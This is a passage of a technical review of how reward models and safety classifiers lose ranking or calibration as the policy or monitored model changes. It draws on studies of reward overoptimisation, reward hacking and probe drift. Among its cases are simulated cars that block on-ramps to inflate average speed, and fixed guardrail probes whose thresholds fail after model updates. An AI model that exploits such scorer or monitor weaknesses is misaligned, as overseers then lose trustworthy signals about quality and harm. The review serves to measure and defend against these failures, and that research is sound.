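The term f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the outputs that score u, and the exponential is the weight that training gives them. With β = 0.1, an output scoring 1 gets 148 times as much weight as one scoring 0.5. As a result, 99.3% of the trained policy's outputs come from the top half of the score range.

The table compares four scorers at β = 0.1. Before training, each has a mean score of 0.50, which equals the mean true reward.

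| How the scorer orders outputs | Pairwise accuracy before training | Mean score after training | Mean true reward after training | Pairwise accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Reversed within the bottom half | 75% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Almost 100% |
| At random within the top half | 87.5% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 51% |
| Reversed within the top half | 75% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1% |

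The two scorers with a reversed half have the same mean score and pairwise accuracy before training. Reversing the bottom half does no harm, but reversing the top half loses three quarters of the possible improvement. It also makes the mean score, which was right before training, 0.30 too high afterwards. The theorem doesn't quite cover the random case, because the score is no longer a function of true reward, but the calculation is the same. The random case is more realistic, since few scorers would reverse a whole range. The random scorer has higher pairwise accuracy before training than the scorer with a reversed bottom half, but it produces a worse policy.

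Comparing scores with labels in each part of the range would reveal the fault before training. If the top half is reversed, for example, outputs scoring 0.9 have a true reward of only 0.6. The average true reward also depends on the amount of optimisation. As β falls, it rises from 0.50 to a peak of about 0.63 near β = 0.2, drops to 0.60 at β = 0.1, and then moves back towards 0.50. The mean score rises throughout.

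How far this applies to real training depends on the assumptions. The assumption that true rewards are evenly spread is mild, because a developer can define an output's true reward as the share of the starting policy's outputs that it beats. The assumption that the score is a function of true reward is more restrictive, because two equally good answers then always get the same score, even if one is much longer. The formula also describes the ideal policy for a given β, which training only approximates. Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy on pairs from a stronger model than on pairs from a weaker one, but better answers may also be closer in quality, so the finding could partly reflect narrowing.

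### Training breaks the correlation between score and quality

A scorer can also work well on everything the starting policy usually writes and fail on what the trained policy writes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a definition of reward hacking on this possibility. A proxy reward, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one, is "correlated" if

r = E[((R̃ − mean of R̃) / σ_R̃) × ((R − mean of R) / σ_R)] > 0

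Here R̃ is the proxy reward, R is the true reward, and the averages and standard deviations are calculated over the behaviour of a chosen base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy achieves a lower average true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes cases where the proxy was poor from the start and cases where the true reward improved less than hoped.

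Their main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. Training on average speed alone led the self-driving cars to block motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average speed. But the cars behind the blockage stopped completely, and the true reward became about 25 times worse than the base policy's. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation under normal driving did not reflect this case.

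Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a pandemic and of insulin treatment, in a small grid world, and in RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In the RLHF test, the true reward fell from 16.37 under the starting policy to 9.16 after training without a penalty. In all five environments, the correlation between the proxy and true reward was clear under the base policy and broke down after training. Unlike narrowing, this is obvious in the averages, because the mean score rises while the mean quality falls. But a developer needs fresh labels to see the fall in quality.

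They also prove how much a correlation guarantees:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² is the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. For best-of-n sampling with distinct scores, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. Suppose scores for one prompt are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with true reward, as they might with a fairly good reward model. For best-of-16, χ² is 7.3 and the proxy gain is 1.77, so the guaranteed gain is only 0.19. For best-of-64, the right-hand side is negative, so true quality may still improve but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it.

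The formula requires that the base policy could have produced every output of the new policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the true reward can be arbitrarily low on outputs the base policy never produces without affecting the correlation. Language models give some probability to almost any text, so the problem for them is rare outputs. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, high scores usually go with real quality early in training, but the link breaks once strong optimisation reaches outputs that were scarce in the scorer's training data.

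### The rise and fall of true reward

The classic measurements of this process come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers, on which they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

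best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n formula came from experiments with n up to 1,000, and a later run confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β for best-of-n, so their gold scores fell more slowly.

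Independent normal noise can't explain the fall. In the example where quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, each extra point of score raises quality by half a point on average. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.5 instead, the gain shrinks to a fifth of a point, but it never becomes negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the reward model's training distribution, while noting that a different kind of noise could also cause it. Errors at the top of the score range are another possible cause, since the scorer with a reversed top half produces a similar rise and fall.

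The best-of-n result doesn't clearly separate these two explanations. All the candidates come from the unchanged initial policy. If a larger n lowers the gold score, some of the answers that the reward model scores highest must be worse than answers it scores slightly lower. These answers may be so rare that an ordinary test set doesn't contain any, in which case the developer can't tell whether the reward model fails at the top of the old distribution or outside it. The fall in gold score under reinforcement learning shows that the reward model gives later versions of the policy higher scores than earlier, better ones. Gao and colleagues did not measure how well it ranked several answers from one version, so their curves are only indirect evidence about within-prompt ranking.

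*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same problem in methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of these methods, as judged by GPT-4, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their theory, true rewards are normally distributed and the best achievable gain is proportional to

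√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reason for the logarithm is that M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as M grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The formula also implies that K should grow in step with log M, because a larger K leaves the policy optimising errors that the data can't correct.

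They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, although log M without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, and no one has yet repeated the experiments with a policy that changes during training.

### The scorer's inputs change meaning

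A reward model or guard model that takes text as input gives the same text the same score, whichever policy generated it. But a linear probe's score for the same text can change when the language model it is applied to is updated. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the language model's activations, which are the numbers the model's network computes while processing text. The probe's weights stay fixed, but updating the language model changes the activations.

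Some changes mainly affect the scale of the scores. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful completions because its average scores for harmful and harmless text had both fallen, although the two classes were still separable.

A rotation is more serious. Suppose the average scores of harmful and harmless texts are two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 if the scores are normal. If the direction that separates the classes turns away from the probe's direction by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the gap is multiplied by cos θ. A turn of 35° lowers the AUROC to 0.88. A turn of 90° lowers it to 0.50, because the probe no longer measures the difference between the classes, even though the activations still contain it.

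Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. He then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced the median AUROC by no more than 0.006. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights, reduced it by about 0.04, and 43% of the probes tested after LoRA lost at least 0.05. Losses were often larger at the strict thresholds that safety systems use. Across all updates, probes for harmful requests lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

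The updated model's activations still contained most of the information the probe needed. Retraining a probe on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair method needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though Duan counted a case as repaired if the probe regained half of its lost AUROC or reached an AUROC of 0.70. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a similar map restored them in all nine cases.

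Large changes in a model do not always harm a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The direction had rotated partly into directions along which the prompts hardly varied, so the probes kept more of the separation than the cosine of that angle would predict.

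The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that use the same alarming words. Duan also used XSTest for one of his four kinds of probe, which was by far the most stable, with a median loss of 0.005. His probes for personal information, which depend on finer details of the text, lost 0.089. The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

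To detect this problem, a developer can run a fixed set of labelled texts, called an anchor set, through each new version of the model. If the probe ranks these texts worse than before, new outputs can't be the cause, because the texts are the same. An unchanged classifier that reads only text would give them the same scores every time.

### Faults of the scorer and properties of the outputs

When the policy's outputs become closer in quality, fresh labels can correct the scorer's probabilities, but they can't improve its ranking beyond what the scorer's information allows. If the spread of quality halves, the scorer's noise must also halve to restore 75% accuracy. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would halve the noise, but reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors, so the real benefit would be smaller. A developer might reasonably accept the lower accuracy,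 because the remaining differences in quality are small.

The scorer's errors among the best outputs exist before training begins, and more labels for average outputs won't correct them. Recalibration helps a little. In the example with the top half reversed, isotonic regression would turn that half into a tie, and training at β = 0.1 would then reach a true reward of 0.74 instead of 0.60. To recover the rest, the scorer has to learn what separates excellent answers from good ones. Zhang and colleagues did this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. They had another model refine each rubric by comparing pairs of excellent answers. On health questions, the policy trained with the refined rubrics beat a stronger reference model 34.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the policy trained with the original rubrics.

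The correlation breaks when the policy starts to write outputs that the scorer misjudges, so a developer can either hold the policy back or improve the scorer. In the RLHF test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.81, and a penalty based on χ², which grows faster for outputs that were very unlikely under the starting policy, raised it to 16.94. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It can keep the gold score from falling, but in their experiments it did not produce a better policy at the same distance from the starting policy.

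A developer can instead collect labels on the new outputs and retrain the reward model. Under the formula from Gao and colleagues, doing this at k equal stages of training would add βd log k to the gold reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which they did not test. The gain comes from correcting errors on unfamiliar outputs, so retraining does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

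When a probe's inputs change meaning, the policy's outputs may be no harder to judge than before, and the developer may not need new labels. Realignment would not help a reward model that reads text.

Refitting the scorer on labelled outputs from the new policy helps tell these cases apart. Nieboer and colleagues did the equivalent with a model that predicts death after a brain injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial on which they built it, and 0.68 and 0.69 in two other studies. Refitting the model left the AUROC at 0.68 in the first of these studies, where the patients were more alike, but raised it to 0.74 in the second, where the old coefficients were wrong. If refitting a reward model or probe restores its ranking, its inputs still contain the necessary information. If it doesn't, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the developer needs a scorer that can detect finer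 or different distinctions.

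## Studies of reward models on changing policies

Researchers need reference labels for outputs from before and after a policy update to test whether a reward model ranks less well afterward. To test calibration, they also need scores that can be converted to probabilities. Most studies meet only some of these conditions. Some swap one language model for another instead of training one, some alter the text artificially, and several measure accuracy but not calibration.

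### Early measurements

In its 2022 assistant project, Anthropic tested calibration on comparisons like those its reward models were trained on. The team grouped pairs of answers by the gap between their scores and checked how often crowdworkers had preferred the higher-scoring answer. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, these rates matched the Bradley–Terry formula very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

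When the team kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, ranking accuracy fell as the threshold rose. This may be partly because two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, which would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated reward model. Accuracy also fell from 74% on the early assistant's answers to 67% on those of the later policies, which fits this pattern.

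The average score was unreliable too. The team split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies to score well on the first model. The two models gave a policy similar scores early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies did not match the reward model's predictions either. Including comparisons from later policies helped. Crowdworkers preferred a policy trained using about 44,000 comparisons drawn equally from the early and later policies to one trained using the same number from the early assistant alone.

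In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy and ECE on the same pairs, but they changed the text rather than the policy. Their reward model compared two English summaries of a post, with human preferences as the reference labels. They then translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

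| Text in translation | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Posts only | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar summaries damaged both ranking and calibration. Unfamiliar posts lowered accuracy slightly while calibration improved, so the two properties can move in opposite directions.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than the reward model's confidence, and ECE rose. When they changed many, confidence fell as well, and ECE ended up lower than on the original text. A reward model with near-chance accuracy is well calibrated if it also gives the two summaries it compares nearly equal scores.

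This result shows good calibration with poor ranking, but it is weak evidence about trained policies. The labels came from people who had read the original summaries, and LeVine and colleagues doubt that those labels still apply to heavily scrambled versions. Unlike random scrambling, training also pushes a policy towards text that the reward model scores highly. A reward model may therefore become less confident on nonsense but stay confident on text that a policy has learned to write to get a high score.

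### Answers from a stronger model

Zhang and colleagues ran a more realistic test of the rubrics in *Chasing the Tail*, using fluent answers from a better language model. On 1,000 training prompts, they compared pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they were going to train, with pairs from Qwen3-8B, a stronger related model. GPT-4.1's choice of the better answer in each pair served as the reference label. A smaller model checked each answer against the rubric five times, and the majority decided which answer the rubric favoured.

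GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubrics from the prompt alone. It then refined them by comparing either "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or "great" answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the last version, the answers came from 16 leading models.

| Rubrics | Accuracy on the weaker model's pairs | Accuracy on the stronger model's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 66.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% |
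| Refined with one great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% |

Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy of 40.3% does not necessarily mean that the rubric ranked answers worse than guessing would. A rubric score is the weighted share of yes-or-no criteria that an answer meets, so two answers can easily get the same score. In one medical example, both answers scored 18 out of 20 under the initial rubric. The refined rubric included a criterion about urgent imaging that only one answer met, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

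If 30% of the stronger model's pairs were ties, the initial rubrics would have misordered only 29.7% of its pairs. They would have ordered 58% of the untied pairs correctly, and their accuracy with half credit for ties would be about 55%. Any tie rate above 19.4% puts the half-credit accuracy above 50%.

Ties probably don't explain the whole drop between the two models. With ties counted as half correct, the models' accuracies would be equal only if ties made up at least 52% of the stronger model's pairs and at most 8% of the weaker model's. A tie between two answers of unequal quality is also a failure to rank them.

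Breaking ties could also account for part of the improvement from refinement. Accuracy on the stronger model's pairs rose by 8.9 points with four great pairs, and breaking ties at random on 18% of pairs would raise it by about as much. But the new criteria also seem to be informative. In the health experiments, the policy trained with the initial rubrics scored 0.300 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts, while the one trained with the great and diverse version scored 0.351.

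The comparison has other limits. If the stronger model's answers are closer together in quality, GPT-4.1's choices between them are probably less reliable too, which would reduce accuracy even if the rubrics were no worse. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so they may agree with its judgements better than they would with a person's. A rubric score is not a probability, so the test measures only ranking.

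The stronger model is only a proxy for a later version of the policy. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then lost quality, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer. One would expect this if ranking among good answers matters, but Zhang and colleagues did not track accuracy during those runs.

### Accuracy during training, and what reweighting restores

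Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracked the reward model's accuracy as a policy trained, though only in a toy task. The policy chose points in a square, and the true reward was a surface with many peaks and valleys. The reward model was a neural network with four hidden units, too simple to reproduce the surface. It learned from comparisons between points that the starting policy had chosen.

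During training, the researchers drew pairs of points from the current policy and checked whether the reward model ranked them in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy was high at first but fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell.

More comparisons from the starting policy would not have prevented this. When a reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, the best fit depends on which outputs people compare, as it does when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose summaries improve with length up to 40 words and get worse beyond that, and a reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If the starting policy mostly writes summaries of 10 to 40 words, the reward model learns that longer is better and orders nearly all pairs correctly. If training then moves the policy to summaries of 45 to 70 words,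 the same rule orders every pair wrongly.

Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. A comparison between answers a and b gets the weight

w = [π_new(a) × π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)]

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities of an answer under the starting policy and the current one. If the current policy is twice as likely to write a and three times as likely to write b, their comparison counts six times. With enough data, the reward model then reaches the best fit for the current policy's answers, and nobody has to label anything new.

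In the summary example, reweighting works only if the starting policy wrote some summaries of more than 40 words. The weights would make comparisons of those summaries count the most, and the reward model would learn that shorter is better. In the toy task, reweighting made the reward model more accurate around the current policy, and the third round of training brought the policy close to the best possible reward.

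For language models, the weights can become extreme. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the weighted data carry about as much information as 390 equally weighted comparisons. The researchers' bound on the reward model's error accordingly grows in proportion to the largest weight.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore made the weights nearly equal in their language-model experiments. They capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. As a result, no comparison could count more than about 0.2% extra, and one that was a million times less probable under the current policy counted only 1.4% less. This correction is far weaker than the one in the theory.

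The full method still produced better policies. For a summarisation model with one billion parameters, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with the full method, averaged over three runs. A larger reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and evaluated the results.

But the method also changes the KL penalty, tying the policy to the version from the previous round instead of to its starting version. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% after two, so the weights themselves may contribute little. Ackermann and colleagues report win rates and reward scores for the language models but no pairwise accuracy, so it is unclear how much ranking ability reweighting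 restored there.

### Retraining without new labels

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) report that a reward model agreed with a simulated human annotator on 56% of pairs of answers from a language model trained with PPO. The training had more than doubled the length of the language model's answers. They give no matching figure for the language model before PPO, so the study shows weak ranking but not how much of the weakness PPO caused.

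Lang and colleagues tried to improve the reward model with artificial preferences. The policy generated ten answers to each prompt, a program grouped them by meaning, and an answer from the largest group counted as better than one from another group. On all prompts, these labels matched the annotator's preferences 55% of the time, no better than the original reward model. Agreement was 59% when they used only prompts for which the largest group held at least half the answers. Retraining with these selected labels raised the policy's win rate from 46.8% to 50.2%.

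In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update part of the reward model at every training step and give it access to the policy's internal activations. They note that late in training, when the answers in a group have become more alike, reward models often give them all nearly identical scores. This is the narrowing described in the previous section, and it can be seen without labels.

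For each update of the reward model, Huang and colleagues treat the highest-scoring answer in a group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Their method raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5 to 8 points over the same training algorithm with a fixed reward model. But the labels come from the reward model's own ranking, so they provide no outside evidence when it has ranked the two answers in the wrong order. Higher win rates alone therefore don't show that such a method repairs ranking errors.

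### Ranking and calibration in one training run

Researchers can measure ranking ability and calibration on a policy in training if the reward is a probability and every answer has a reliable label. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* meets both conditions. Its reward model has 26 billion parameters and estimates the probability that a maths answer is correct.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used this reward, still calibrated on other models' answers, to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps. At each step, the policy generated eight answers to each of 32 problems. The answer-key labels for these 25,600 answers did not influence training. In a second run, the reward came from a comparison judge that used the same underlying language model and calibration method but took its probabilities from next-token predictions.

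| Measure on the policy's own answers | Calibrated reward | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Mean score minus success rate during training | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Only correct answer of eight ranked first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

The calibrated reward stayed slightly too low throughout, but the gap did not grow as the policy changed. The calibration therefore carried over from other models' answers to those of a policy being trained on the scores. Ranking was also good overall, though the lowest row shows how much a pooled AUROC can overstate a scorer's ranking ability.

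The AUROC and ECE are calculated over the whole run, so they could hide a late decline. If AUROC had been 0.97 for the first 80 steps and 0.90 for the last 20, the overall figure would still be about 0.956. The gap between mean score and success rate is the only measure published for each stage of training. The same records could show whether within-prompt ranking got worse during training, but researchers would have to combine several steps, because a single step has only about 14 groups with both right and wrong answers.

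The shift was also fairly mild. The policy's accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Training on the answer key had nearly the same effects, so the longer answers are not a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward. The reward model was about 15 times larger than the policy, which probably made the answers easier to judge. A smaller reward model or a longer run might give a different result.

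Each reward was used in only one training run. The policy trained with the comparison judge reached 75.5% on the maths test, and the 1.3-point difference between the two policies is within the noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better calibration or ranking produced a better policy.

### Hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The reward model still separated correct from incorrect answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. But its mean predicted probability of correctness was 0.28, and only 17% of the answers were correct.

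ECE was 0.11, equal to the gap between the mean score and the success rate. The two can be equal only if the errors in all score bins have the same sign, so the reward model's scores were too high across almost the whole range. Comparing the mean score with the success rate in a small labelled sample would have revealed this.

A change in the success rate may explain much of the miscalibration. Of the answers used to fit the calibration, 36% were correct. If the success rate were the only difference, a drop from 36% to 17% would require subtracting about 1.0 from every logit, which would turn a score of 0.50 into 0.27. This explanation is also consistent with the scores being too low on the full set of training problems, which was easier. The starting policy succeeded in at least half its attempts on 69% of those problems.

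A fresh calibration sample should therefore help, although Agnihotri and Kapoor have not yet tried one on hard problems. On programming answers, refitting with 100 labels reduced ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

The pooled AUROC would have fallen even if the reward model ranked answers to each problem as well as before, because removing the easy problems also removes many easy comparisons between problems. The share of wrong answers that scored above 0.50 stayed at 9–10% throughout training, so there is no sign that the policy learned to produce wrong answers that score highly. The failure came mainly from the choice of problems and would probably have been present at the first step, before the policy had changed.

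### Has a correct average hidden a loss of ranking?

None of the studies in the table below shows a reward model that kept a correct average but lost its ranking ability on a trained policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* could have shown this, but its pooled ranking was good, and it does not report ranking at each stage. The closest match is the experiment with heavily scrambled summaries, but it involved no trained policy and its labels were doubtful.

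Most reward models can't show this failure in its simplest form, because a raw Bradley–Terry reward includes an arbitrary constant and so has no correct average. Researchers could instead compare expected and actual pairwise accuracy as the policy trains, but these studies did not. Neither did Shum and colleagues, who measured AUROC and ECE on stored attempts, nor Razin and colleagues, who compared accuracy on stored and on-policy answers.

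| Study | What changed | Reference label | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, all problems | Policy in training | Answer key | Good over the whole run; no figures by stage | Average stayed slightly too low; gap stable |
| *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, hard problems | Harder problems, then training | Answer key | Largely held | Failed: scores too high |
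| LeVine and colleagues, heavy scrambling | Random changes to words | Human preferences for the original text | Failed | Better than on the original text |
| LeVine and colleagues, translated summaries | Language of the summaries | Human preferences for the original text | Weakened | Weakened |
| Anthropic's 2022 project | Successive policies, with the final reward model trained on all of them | Crowdworkers' choices | Lower on later policies' answers | Good on familiar data; predicted gains did not match people's ratings |
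| Ackermann and colleagues, toy task | Policy in training | Exact true reward | Failed, then improved with reweighting | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stronger model in place of the weaker one | GPT-4.1's choices | Weakened, though ties make the size uncertain | Not measured |
| Lang and colleagues | Policy after training | Simulated annotator | Weak, with no earlier figure for comparison | Not measured |

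## Studies of safety classifiers when the monitored model changes

Updating a monitored model can change its activations, its outputs, or both. Most published tests use activation-based classifiers and a fixed set of prompts, so they provide better evidence about changes in activations than about changes in outputs.

### A simulated update

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most severe failure. The researchers took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. They used two Qwen language models to turn each comment into an embedding, a vector of 896 or 1,024 numbers, and scaled it to length 1. They trained a logistic regression on 7,000 embeddings to predict toxicity. They then kept this classifier fixed and, without updating either language model, imitated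 an update by adding random perturbations to the 2,000 test embeddings.

AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to 0.50, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. Mean confidence in the verdicts fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of the wrong verdicts. ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6%, although a figure in the same paper gives 6.1% and 26.9%.

Calibration failed along with the ranking. Mean confidence was 21 percentage points above accuracy, and this gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE. A developer who watched only mean confidence might have missed the collapse, but about a hundred labels would have been enough to reveal a gap that large. Sahoo and colleagues report confidence, not the mean harm score, so we don't know whether the classifier still estimated the share of toxic comments correctly.

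They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate from other text. However, their instruction-tuned model has 4 billion parameters and their base model has 0.6 billion, so size could also explain the difference.

### How large is a 2% drift?

Sahoo and colleagues describe the perturbation that breaks the classifier, σ = 0.02, as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1°. According to their appendix, though, the Gaussian version adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. In 896 dimensions, the total length of the noise is

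σ√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by arctan(0.60), or about 31°. A perturbation with a total length of 0.02 would turn it by about 1°, but the formula describes a perturbation 30 times larger. The appendix's signal-to-noise calculation also multiplies σ² by 896.

Even this much noise doesn't obviously explain an AUROC of 0.50. According to the appendix, the signal has an estimated 2.8 times the variance of the noise. If the scores are normally distributed, adding that noise would lower a classifier's AUROC only from 0.90 to about 0.84. The noise would need a standard deviation more than 15 times the typical size of the signal to make the AUROC indistinguishable from chance on 2,000 comments. Most scores would then be close to 0 or 1, and mean confidence would rise instead of falling to 0.73.

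Another simulated update adds the same vector to every embedding. This shifts every logit of a linear classifier by the same amount, so their order stays the same, and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards should change it only slightly. Yet the paper reports near-chance AUROC for this update too. Someone should repeat the experiment before developers rely on its threshold.

Sahoo and colleagues warn in the appendix that their perturbations "may not reflect real model update drift mechanisms", and they list the size of the drift in real updates as unknown. Tsatsos reports figures for distillation (training on a stronger model's reasoning). Across his four model families, the distilled model's activations for individual prompts had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base model's, or angles of 16° to 38°. His fixed probes still ranked XSTest prompts almost as well as before.

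A turn of 31° is therefore plausible. The main difference is probably that Gaussian noise moves each text in its own random direction, while a real update passes all texts through the same changed network. Similar texts can then move together, so a classifier can still separate the classes.

### Real updates and fixed thresholds

Even if an update preserves the ranking, the old threshold may no longer be suitable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on 16 updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained linear probes on the old model to detect harmful prompts and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the probes and threshold unchanged to the new model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets and the rest on one, for a total of 18 tests.

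AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another. These are five of the 18:

| Update | AUROC before and after | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 0.917, 0.911 | 17.4 | 40%, 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 0.920, 0.921 | 6.8 | 41%, 68% |
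| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 0.916, 0.916 | 3.2 | 42%, 57% |
| OLMo-2-7B, between two stages of post-training | 0.986, 0.986 | 1.05 | 83%, 84% |
| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier of 17.4 is an average over many random splits of the data, so it differs from the ratio of those two rates. The change in the last row is more dangerous because the probe missed far more harmful prompts, while its AUROC fell by only 0.004.

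In every test where false positives at least doubled, recall rose too, because the scores of harmful and benign prompts had both risen. This is the opposite of a classifier whose average score stays correct while its ranking fails. The prompts were the same before and after the update, so a rise in the mean score would itself have been a warning. Shire and Kim did not measure ECE or compare the mean score with the share of harmful prompts.

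In the first nine tests, resetting the threshold with 1,000 stored benign prompts returned the false-positive rate to about 1% but did not always restore recall. After the Mistral-7B update in the first row, recall at the new threshold was 35%, down from 40% before the update. On the second dataset, recall fell from 71% to 63%, although AUROC fell by only 0.004. These losses came from worse ranking among the highest-scoring prompts.

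The recall of Duan's probes at a strict threshold likewise fell far more than their AUROC. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), recall at a 1% false-positive rate varied by up to 34 percentage points between models, although the detectors' AUROC on those models was above 0.96.

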